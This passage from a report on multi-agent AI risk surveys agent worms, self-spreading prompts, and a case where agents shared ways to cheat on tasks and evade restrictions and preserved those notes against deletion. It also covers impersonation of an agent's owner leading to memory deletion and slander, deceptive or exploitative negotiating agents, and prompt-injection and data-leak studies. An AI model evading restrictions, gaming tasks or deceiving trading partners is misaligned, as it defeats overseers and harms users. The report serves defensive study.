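A warning also does nothing against a worm that spreads without persuading anyone. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes a prototype that breaks into computers and runs its own language model on the more powerful ones. In an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of about 20 in seven days. Fixing known software flaws would help against this worm, though it would do little against a persuasive message.

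### Spread without a visible instruction

A filter can check messages for instructions to pass them on. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studies influence that contains no such clue to its purpose. Language models associate some unrelated things with each other. For example, one model became more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal after it was told to love the number 613.

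The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find the strongest associations. They then told the first of six agents to favour one of these numbers and share its enthusiasm. Each agent wrote a message to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal. Most tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and some used Llama-3.1-8B.

The bias reached the end of the chain but weakened on the way. Compared with random numbers, the best number for "lion" made the first agent about 66 times as likely to name the animal, and the sixth agent about 6 times as likely. The comparison with random numbers matters because talking about any number could change the answers considerably. For the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

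The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that had made the model answer more truthfully with numbers that had made it less truthful. The difference in accuracy averaged 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The conversation itself did more harm, since the third agent scored over four points below the model's normal 78.7% with either kind of number. The later conference version of *Thought Virus* has a more modest subtitle, with "Spreading Subliminal Biases" in place of "Viral Misalignment".

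The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they tested different kinds of spread. The messages used by Papadopoulos and colleagues could keep their strength from one agent to the next, but only because they included an instruction to copy them. This made them easy to stop, because the warning taught agents to recognise that instruction. The bias in *Thought Virus* is hard to detect because it contains nothing obvious for a filter to block, and it survives rewording, but it fades as it spreads and had little effect on anything important.

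An attack that was both strong and hidden would be much more worrying. Neither study found one, but Papadopoulos and colleagues say they can't rule one out, because their method tends to produce messages with explicit instructions to spread. Anderson suggests that their mind viruses may also have been easy to stop because the ideas that would emerge and spread among real agents are hard to simulate.

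### What raises or lowers spread in practice

Attacks spread more easily among agents that share a model, since a message that works on one copy will probably work on the next. The hidden associations in *Thought Virus* depend on this, because each is specific to a model. In a mixed population, some messages reach agents that resist them. If half of the 20 readers in the earlier example ran a model that always refused, *R* would fall from 2 to 1. But the average can mislead when similar agents cluster together. A company whose agents all run on one susceptible model could have an outbreak even if *R* is below 1 across the wider network.

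Automatic reading schedules speed up an outbreak by increasing the number of contacts. An OpenClaw agent that checks a forum at every heartbeat does so 48 times a day, including while its owner is asleep. If it also posts without approval, the number of infected agents might double within hours rather than days.

In the paired tests, agents with a coding task spread the messages less than idle ones, mostly because the task distracted them from passing the messages on. This suggests that tests on idle agents overstate the risk to busy ones, but distraction is not a reliable defence.

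Fast removal lowers *R* directly, but cleaning agents one at a time may not be enough, because infected neighbours can reinfect them. Once an infection is widespread, owners might have to reset most of the infected agents at once. Warning agents during clean-up makes reinfection less likely, and in some tests the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Owners also have to find everything the message left behind. Yang and colleagues point out that the way a system stores memories, summaries and plans determines whether anyone can later trace and repair the affected ones.

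### Outbreaks outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, no self-sustaining outbreak among AI agents is known to have occurred outside a laboratory, although the available studies and reports mostly date from before October. Måløy's worm affects a real product, but it was a researcher's demonstration.

Moltbook offered good conditions for an outbreak, and some people or agents tried to start one. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to 18 March 2026 and found about 2,000 that seemed intended to spread themselves, from only about 400 authors. In the most prominent case, a post asked agents to write in a particular community and to repeat the full invitation each time. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, but activity soon died out after the seven stopped. A campaign for an invented religion lasted slightly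 longer after its main promoter slowed down, perhaps because people had become interested in it. The search used keywords to find explicit attempts, so it could have missed subtler ones.

The nearest case to an outbreak so far comes from a German-language wiki for programmers. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report, describes more than 15,000 edits there by AI agents that it attributes to OpenAI. The agents used the wiki to share ways of cheating on their tasks and avoiding restrictions. When an administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backups, including one whose name started with "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted last. The notes survived some attempts at removal, and agents left directions to help others find them. But the article does not show that reading a note caused agents to recruit more agents, which an outbreak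 would require. The agents may have come to the wiki independently because they had similar tasks.

Attackers may also have had little reason to work harder on self-spreading messages. On a site like Moltbook, any post can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts is easier. Self-spreading messages are more useful when attackers can't reach the target directly, such as when a company's agent has access to payments but only receives messages from other internal agents.

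## False identities and manipulated reputations

If new accounts cost almost nothing, an attacker can pose as many participants on a platform without infecting other agents. Agents judge strangers partly by their names, their ratings and what others say about them, and an attacker can fake all of these.

### Four kinds of deception

Suppose agents book repair firms through an online marketplace and rate them afterwards. A dishonest firm could cheat in several ways:

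- *Impersonation:* it poses as a well-known competitor and takes bookings on the strength of that name.
- *Sybil attack:* it registers hundreds of accounts that all praise it.
- *Whitewashing:* after too many complaints, it drops its account and comes back as a new firm.
- *False accusation:* it reports that a competitor stole from customers.

Passwords can stop impersonation but not a Sybil attack, because each of the attacker's accounts can have its own genuine password. Limiting each owner to one account at a time would stop a Sybil attack but not whitewashing, in which the attacker abandons an account with a bad reputation before opening a new one. An agent can also make a false accusation under its own identity.

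### What a better rating costs

Say 100 honest ratings give the firm an average of 2 stars, and it adds 200 false ratings of five stars:

(100 × 2 + 200 × 5) / 300 = 4

The 200 false identities cost $20 at 10 cents each and $1,000 at $5 each, which may be too much for a small repair firm but not for someone running a large fraud. In general, raising the average of *n* honest ratings from *h* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *h*)/(5 − *t*) false five-star ratings. This number rises steeply as *t* approaches 5. In this example, an average of 4.5 would take 500.

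The $1,000 figure assumes that the attacker uses each identity once. If someone with 200 accounts sells ratings to 50 firms, the cost per firm falls back to $20. A fee also deters honest customers. If it drove away 80 of the 100 and the other 20 still gave an average of 2 stars, the attacker would need only 40 false ratings, which would cost $200.

### Telling one party from many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why false identities are hard to rule out. It considers networks in which a computer stores copies of a file with several strangers, in case one of them is hostile. The copies give no protection if one machine is posing as all of them. The computer can observe only identities, such as cryptographic keys, and has to work out whether different parties are behind them. Without a trusted authority, it can test the identities itself or rely on identities it has already accepted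 to vouch for them.

The only direct way to test whether identities belong to different parties is to set tasks that one party could not do alone. For example, each identity might have to solve a puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 100 times as much computing power can pass as 100 participants. All the tests have to happen at once, because otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another for any number of identities.

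Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has three accounts can admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can exploit members who do not coordinate when they test newcomers. With 300 honest members, it can present a different identity to each group of three in turn and end up with 100 identities, each with three honest vouchers.

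Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, unless all participants have nearly equal resources and test each other simultaneously, which is unrealistic in a large system. A test that consumes enough resources still limits how many identities an attacker can maintain, so an attack is not always worthwhile. A central authority is not a complete solution either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that the authority issues only one identity to each party.

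Some systems implicitly rely on an outside authority. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so its security depended on the organisation that allocates them, and an unrelated change to the address system could weaken it. Agents that identify themselves by web domain may depend on an outside authority in the same way. Each identity then costs as much as a domain, or almost nothing if a service counts each subdomain as a separate party.

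### Starting again under a new name

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) recommends developing reputation or risk scores to help detect malicious agents. Such scores are useful only if an agent cannot easily get rid of a bad one.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem as a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's past actions. If players cannot change their names, they can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round.

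If players can change names freely, however, a player can cheat, collect 2 points and return as a newcomer. One remedy is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time, which newcomers tolerate until they have a record of their own. These "dues" discourage players from starting over, but they also fall on honest newcomers. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), where *α* is the share of players who leave and are replaced in each round. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players change each round and 14% if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes.

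The proof covers turnover of up to just under 30% per round, but turnover among AI agents could be much higher. If an owner starts a new agent for each task, every agent is a newcomer unless reputation is tied to the owner.

A good record is weak evidence that an agent isn't planning a single large theft. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) observes that false identities can behave well at first and attack later. In a backup network, for example, throwing away someone's data does far more harm than storing it did good.

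Friedman and Resnick assume in their model that the public record is accurate, so it does not cover false accusations. On the auction site eBay, the record consisted of users' comments about each other, and people apparently hesitated to leave negative ones for fear of getting one in return. After a mix-up, one seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment. A malicious complaint can exert the same pressure as an honest one.

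### The accounts on Moltbook

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 each. The site did not limit how fast accounts could be registered, so a simple program could have created millions of them. It also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

An agent reading the site had no basis for assuming that accounts that agreed with each other had independent owners. These figures do not show that 17,000 people were running Sybil attacks, however, because a few owners may have registered most of the agents and many accounts may never have posted.

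Wiz also found that a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million access tokens. An agent's software sends a token to prove which account it is using, so anyone who had one could post and send messages as that agent. Attackers could therefore have exploited the reputations that other agents had earned, including those with the highest scores. For a while, outsiders could also edit any post on the site. Moltbook's maintainer closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz reported the first. Wiz did not establish whether attackers had already used the tokens, but it questioned the integrity of all posts, votes and scores from the period.

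### A false owner and a false alarm

An attacker can impersonate someone without their token if the target trusts display names. In the OpenClaw trial, Ash refused a researcher's requests for information about other users. The researcher then changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. Ash refused again because the account's user ID, which stays the same when the name changes, was not Chris's. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It followed the researcher's orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and persona. The researcher was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access.

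Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's fixed user ID in the agent's standing instructions. This would help on Discord, but other services may have no such ID, and it would not help if someone took over the owner's account.

In another test, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claimed to be their real owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents suspected a trick and asked for confirmation through Andy's Discord account. Andy replied that he was still himself, which satisfied them. They reached the right conclusion, but an impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account. They rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have convinced them.

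After the two-week trial, one researcher posed as Chris in the same way and falsely told Ash that a certain person was trying to harm him. She asked Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and several of them asked the researcher about the message within minutes. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

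This was one attempt on one agent, so it doesn't indicate how often such slander would succeed. It does show that when agents can warn each other, as Doug warned Mira, a false warning can arrive by the same route as a true one. The recipient needs to know who first made the claim and on what evidence, since an honest agent may pass on a false claim.

### How identity schemes work

Most schemes depend on a pair of cryptographic keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign text, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

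**Signed descriptions.** A company signs a description of its agent, such as an agent card, and publishes it along with the public key. Another agent fetches both and uses the key to check the signature. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes a common format for describing agents that sign their web requests. A valid signature proves that the key holder approved the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. A fraudster can sign a flattering description of a fraudulent agent, and someone who breaks into a company's domain may be able to replace both the card and the key.

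**Signed web requests.** Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way for an automated program to identify itself to a website:

1. The program's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address.
2. The program signs each request and states in a header where to find the keys.
3. The website fetches the right key and checks the signature.

In slides of the same title, Major and Meunier (2025) include a one-time value so that an eavesdropper cannot reuse a copied request. Patton (2025), an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, still worried that signatures might not be enough. He and a colleague proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries the request. A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key signed the request, but if the operator is a platform with millions of users, as it may be, the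 signature alone does not show which user's agent was involved.

Signed credentials can bind an agent to its owner. A bank or government checks a person's identity and gives them a signed digital credential. The person then signs a grant that names the agent's key, what the agent may do and when the grant expires. When the agent makes a request, the service checks both signatures, whether the grant is still valid, and whether it covers the action. According to Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU*, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer wants each grant to also state whether the agent may pass its authority on to others.

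Biometric Update's *Indicio* gives an example from a company that promotes such credentials. A traveller called Sarah gives her assistant the login for her airline account so that it can watch fares. One night, the assistant redeems 120,000 of her miles. The airline cannot tell whether Sarah, her husband or an intruder was responsible. If the assistant had presented a grant that covered only watching fares, the airline could have refused the redemption. But if the grant had also covered redeeming miles, an attacker could have hijacked the assistant through prompt injection and still passed every check.

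**Deposits.** The owner hands over money and loses it if the agent breaks the rules. Friedman and Resnick mention this as an alternative to an entry fee, but note that it requires a central authority to judge who has misbehaved. A deposit proves that the owner has something to lose, but not who they are. Honest owners get their money back, but so do attackers who aren't caught. With $5 deposits and a one-in-five chance of losing each, the 200 false ratings would cost $200 on average instead of $1,000. Deposits can also make false accusations more attractive, because the victim may lose money as well as customers.

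| Scheme | Impersonation | Sybil attacks and whitewashing | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed descriptions and requests | Stops anyone who lacks the key | Little help, since new keys are free | Can show which key holder made the claim |
| Owner credentials | Stops anyone who lacks the keys | Help if each owner gets only one identity and services can recognise it | Can show who is answerable for the claim |
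| Deposits | No help | Raise the cost of each new account | May make it worse |

A hostile or hijacked agent can pass all of these checks. iProov, an identity verification company, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that an agent can log in with a valid passkey even though nobody has verified what it is supposed to be doing.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

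Some businesses are blocking agents rather than waiting for a better system. United Airlines said on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, after seeing exposed data, unintended purchases and changes to accounts. This also shuts out honest customers' agents. If every agent had to identify its owner, an airline could admit the honest ones, and a victim would know whom to hold responsible. Friedman and Resnick's model gives another reason to make identification compulsory: when nobody can change names, newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they have built a reputation.

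The most serious objection is the loss of privacy. An agent that shows the same key everywhere lets websites track where its owner travels, as Biometric Update notes. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function without some anonymity.

They propose a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per community, and explain it with an envelope and carbon paper. A person writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that this person has not had a pseudonym before and signs the unopened envelope, so that the signature comes through onto the letter. The person can then show the letter to the community. Cryptographic signatures can achieve the same result. Someone expelled for fraud cannot return with a second certified pseudonym, although neither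 the community nor the intermediary knows who they are. The intermediary could still guess by watching when new pseudonyms appear, so people should wait a random time before using theirs. The scheme also assumes that everyone starts with one key tied to their true identity, so it still needs Douceur's trusted authority.

Compulsory identification can exclude people too. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats may be too high for poor users. Credentials avoid the fee but shut out anyone without documents that the issuers accept. Services could reduce this problem by demanding proof only for risky actions, so that an unidentified agent could read and post but not move money.

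A company that runs a central list of approved agents sees every check, can charge for it and can shut an agent out. Portable credentials reduce this control, because a service can verify them without contacting the issuer. But each service still chooses which issuers to trust, and a large platform could accept only its own credentials. Delta Air Lines instead lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. This avoids a new gatekeeper, but a customer whose agent is hijacked may have to bear the loss.

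Much of the dispute over compulsory identification comes from using the word "identity" for several different requirements. A reliable rating system needs to limit each person to one vote, but it doesn't need their name. Preventing whitewashing, in which someone escapes a bad reputation by starting a new account, requires a pseudonym that the person cannot replace. A payment service needs someone who can be made to repay a loss. The case for compulsory identification is therefore strong for payments and account changes but weak for public discussion. Even for payments, it would make identified agents more attractive to hijack, so owners would still have to protect them.

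### Standards in late 2026

As of December 2026, the standards are unfinished, and the largest gap concerns what an agent is allowed to do. In November, Eichholtzer rated existing government systems as strong at checking the identity of the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Sarah's airline would need to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority, but the means to do so was still "to be built", according to Biometric Update.

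NIST began its work in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. In October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. A project to demonstrate the principles was still being planned, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk.

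The draft for signed web requests is further along but not yet a standard, and its current version expires in March 2027. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a meeting in San Francisco where several IETF groups discussed agent identity. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, scheduled the first in-person meeting of its own group on the subject for 30 November. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium than the number of organisations involved might suggest.

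According to Biometric Update, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that more of the people NIST had heard from wanted to adapt existing identity standards than to replace them. Adapting them seems sensible for keys and logins, which companies have long used for people and software. Existing standards help less with limiting delegated authority, especially when one agent passes a task to an agent with a different owner.

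## Deception and exploitation in trade and negotiation

An agent that has proved its identity and earned a good record can still cheat the agents it trades with. It doesn't need a stolen password or a hidden instruction, because trading gives it ordinary reasons to make claims, ask questions and propose prices. The target then harms itself by overpaying, revealing a secret or buying goods that don't exist.

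*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a bag of rice to explain what two traders are bargaining over. The buyer can get the same rice elsewhere for $2, and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1. These are their reservation prices, the limits beyond which each is better off walking away. Any price between the two leaves both better off, and the $1 difference is the surplus they have to divide. A price of $1.50 divides it equally. At $1.95 the seller gets nearly all of it, but the buyer still gains five cents. At $2.30 the buyer pays 30 cents more than the rice costs elsewhere.

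### Where hard bargaining ends

Negotiators expect each other to hide their reservation prices, open with extreme offers and threaten to walk away. An agent that does these things is self-interested rather than hostile. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rate an agent's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4. An outright lie scores 0, a misleading but technically true statement scores 1, and withholding the limit without lying scores 2. An agent that is open while still pursuing its own interest scores 3, and one that helps the other side at its own expense scores 4.

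A low score does not show how much harm a statement can do. Suppose the rice seller's agent falsely claims that it can't go below $1.90. The buyer's agent may pay more than it had to, but it knows its own limit of $2, so the deal won't leave it worse off. If the seller's agent claims to have rice that it doesn't have, the buyer can lose everything it pays.

One workable distinction is that hard bargaining affects how two parties divide a gain, while an attack gets the target to accept a deal that its owner would refuse if they knew the facts, or takes something that was never part of the deal, such as medical records. Threats can be sorted in much the same way. An agent that threatens not to buy is only withholding a benefit. A threat to post many false ratings of a shop unless it lowers its price is extortion, because carrying it out would leave the shop worse off than if it had never dealt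 with the agent. The distinction isn't always sharp, since a false claim about a rival offer may only shift the price, but it can also end a deal that both sides wanted.

*BazaarBench* (2026), a test for marketplaces where agents trade on behalf of private individuals, includes a hostile agent instructed to list items it does not own, exaggerate their condition, offer the same item several times, close sales without evidence of an exchange and ask for personal data in the free text of a message. It is also instructed to exploit its existing good ratings.

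Sellers' agents may find some of these tricks on their own. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which nobody told them to abuse the rating system. When the researchers probed the agents' intentions, 43% of the probes showed a plan to exploit the opening rounds, before buyers had gathered much feedback, and 16% showed a plan to exploit the delay between a bad sale and its effect on the rating. These figures measure intent rather than completed frauds.

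### Lies about the price

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested whether agents lie in a negotiation and whether lying helps them. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, both named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price and ran 320 trials for each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

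With every model, the agent that knew both limits did worse, although game theory predicts that it should do better because it can hold out for a price just inside the other's limit. When only the seller's agent knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 29% of the surplus as the seller and 70% as the buyer, and the rest was lost when the agents made no deal. When only the buyer's agent knew them, the seller got 68%.

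The better-informed agents' average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, which corresponds to misleading statements rather than plain lies, but misleading the other side did not get them better prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that they conceded to extreme opening prices that the uninformed agents had set out of ignorance. An agent may doubt a claim such as "my costs are high", but an opening price contains no claim to doubt and can still pull the final price towards it. One passage in the paper attributes the uneven prices to the uninformed agents' credulity, but the paper's tables show that those agents did better.

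This is only mildly reassuring, because training can produce agents that do exploit the other side. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, without rewarding deception. As a seller facing the untrained model, it raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. With the stronger method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the typical buyer lost money by trading. The seller's honesty score also fell by up to 0.72 points.

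When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, the messages stayed bland and polite while the offers moved past the other side's limit. A filter that checks messages for lies could miss this, but a simple program that compares each offer with the owner's limit would catch it. The training also led to fewer deals, so the two sides together ended up with less than before.

The honesty scores come from GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five language models tested. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so an agent faced no later consequences for lying.

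### When to believe a lone source

An agent can check a claim by comparing several sources, as in the test with one lying scout among four. Anthropic compared each model in that test with two simple rules: "trust everyone", which averages all the reports, and "learn who lies", which ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to "learn who lies", the better rule. The weaker Sonnet models would have done better if they had been more suspicious, because the scout that disagreed with the others was the liar.

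The same suspicion does harm in Anthropic's test with job candidates, where only one member of the group knew each decisive fact. An agent that shares such a fact looks much like the lying scout, because it disagrees with everyone else and nobody can confirm its claim.

No single level of trust suits both tests, so an agent would do better to ask whether a report contradicts other reports or adds new information. Two scouts who report different speeds for the same road cannot both be right, so a third report on that road is good evidence about who is lying. But a colleague who mentions that a candidate lost a lawsuit doesn't contradict colleagues who never claimed to know about lawsuits. Their agreement on other matters is no evidence against the claim, and the sensible response is to look for a way to check it.

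A buyer's agent often can't check a seller's claims against other reports, because only the seller knows what is in the warehouse. Human traders handle this with arrangements such as reputations and courts, which penalise lying but don't make anyone better at judging what is true. Anthropic argues that agents don't yet have equivalents.

### When one side has the better agent

Owners can also lose money without being deceived if the other side uses a stronger model. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. Each model played both roles against every other model, with 50 products and five budgets per product.

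Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed to measure how much money a weaker agent loses its user. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, buyers got 6.1% off the retail price. Buyers who used weaker models against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more than when both sides used it. Sellers with weaker models did worse, with average prices 7% to 14% lower. The researchers describe this as sellers "earning" less, but the figures are for revenue. The percentage loss of profit would be larger, since the wholesale cost stays the same.

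Some losses came from agents breaking their owners' rules. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. Most of the larger models did either in fewer than 3% of cases. All nine models are now old, so the gaps between current models may be quite different.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025, with no human involvement after an initial interview. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market whose deals did not count. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5.

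For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. Participants barely noticed the difference between the models, rating the fairness of their deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of 28 people who were represented by each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, so an owner could not compensate for a weak agent with tougher instructions.

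None of this was an attack by the distinction drawn above, but it does mean that an owner's satisfaction is poor evidence that their agent wasn't exploited. A completed deal is also poor evidence. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply contracts, agents agreed in over 98% of cases but took about three rounds, when ideally rational traders would have needed one or two. With the cost of delay included, they kept only about two thirds of the possible value.

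### Private facts as bargaining power

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers' agents paid more than the listed retail price. This usually happened because the seller's agent had asked about the budget early in the conversation. The buyer's agent often revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller's agent then named a price close to the budget, even if that was above the list price, and the buyer's agent accepted. Even without such a leak, a large budget could lead a buyer's agent to pay more, because agents with more money to spend bargained less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

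*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) studies such leaks in more detail. An assistant with access to its user's emails, calendar and financial records plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with a service provider's agent. The provider's agent is hostile but can attack only through conversation. It makes requests that seem relevant to the task and gives a plausible reason for each. The study includes 611 attempts to obtain private data and 253 to get the assistant to do something harmful, such as buying unnecessary extras or cancelling appointments.

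An assistant can't withhold all information, because the provider needs some of it. For example, one home buyer's partner has parents who visit every month from Vancouver. The assistant may tell the estate agent that the couple needs room for family visits, but not who visits, how often or from where. The test therefore distinguishes data that are unrelated to the task, data that are related but private, and data that are useful if the assistant makes them less specific.

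All seven models leaked data. In the travel tests, GPT-5 gave away the targeted data in 89% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28%. Data useful to the task leaked most often. In the insurance tests, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed details in 94% of attempts on data that it should have made less specific, and in 58% of attempts on data unrelated to the task. Relevance to the subject also made leaks more likely. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked health information in 96% of attempts when the subject was insurance, and in 50% when it was a house.

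Claude Sonnet 4 carried out only 4% of the harmful actions in the travel tests but leaked private information in 56% of the privacy attacks, so resistance to one attack does not reliably predict resistance to the other. GPT-5 was vulnerable to both. It accepted unwanted extras or options that went against the user's preferences in half of the travel tests on upselling and two thirds of the insurance ones.

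Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, though their figures support this only loosely. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked little, but it also completed only 65% of the plan, and an assistant that does less has fewer occasions to share information. Grok 3 made the most complete travel plans yet leaked less than GPT-5, so a model can plan thoroughly without leaking the most.

Long conversations give an attacker more chances, though how much this helps depends on the model. *Loose Lips* (2026) measured leaks between small open models. With one set of instructions, a 4-billion-parameter model leaked in 16% of one-round conversations and 50% of six-round ones. A model twice that size stayed at about 24%.

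A defence based on ordinary privacy norms would fail to protect some of the facts most useful to an opponent. Under these norms, information can be shared if it suits the setting, as when a patient describes symptoms to a doctor. A budget suits a conversation about a purchase, but revealing it still costs the buyer money. *Loyal Agents* (2026) makes this point about opponents who probe for facts they can use against an agent's owner. The agent therefore has to consider what the recipient could do with a fact, as well as whether the question is normal.

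### Predictable choices

If an agent always reacts in the same way, anyone who knows the pattern can exploit it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in a market simulated at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

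A customer's benefit was the value of the order minus its price. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the dishes, or at zero if the order lacked even one requested dish or feature. If a meal normally costs $10, a customer who pays $9 for the right one gains $11, and one who pays $14 gains $6. A customer who asked for parking and pays $14 at a restaurant that falsely promised it loses all $14.

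Some businesses' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all of them. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews.

The strongest pattern was a preference for the first offer received, which agents took in 60% to 100% of cases. They almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 with contractors it was only 4.5 times (60% against 13%). A business could profit from this without making false claims, by sending a mediocre offer very quickly. It is less certain that the customers in this test lost anything. In a companion test on the order of search results, the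 three businesses were identical, and it makes sense to take the first of several identical offers.

Other results suggest that the habit can harm customers. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra results brought in more poor early offers, which the agents then accepted.

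The 2026 studies cover related questions with other models but do not repeat this experiment. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) found a similar weakness in sellers' agents, which fixated on the bids they already had instead of looking for other buyers. This makes it less likely that the first-offer habit was specific to one simulated market.

### The sandwich trade

Public blockchains are probably the longest-running open markets in which strangers' programs exploit each other. Most of these programs are simple trading bots without a language model, and they show what can happen when anyone can see what another program is about to do.

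On many blockchains, people exchange currencies through a pool, a program that holds two currencies and sets the price by a fixed rule. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds 100 A and 100 B, the product is 10,000. If a trader adds 10 A, the pool holds 110 A, so the amount of B must fall to 10,000/110 ≈ 90.91, and the trader receives 9.09 B. Each purchase of B makes the next one more expensive.

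Pending trades are often public for a few seconds before they take effect, and a bot can pay to have its own trades placed before and after someone else's. This is a sandwich trade. Without fees, it works like this:

| Step | Pool afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker swaps 10 A | 110 A, 90.91 B | Attacker receives 9.09 B |
| Victim swaps 10 A | 120 A, 83.33 B | Victim receives 7.58 B |
| Attacker swaps 9.09 B back | 108.20 A, 92.42 B | Attacker receives 11.80 A |

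The attacker starts with 10 A and ends with 11.80 A, a gain of about 1.8 A. The victim receives 7.58 B instead of 9.09 B, one sixth less.

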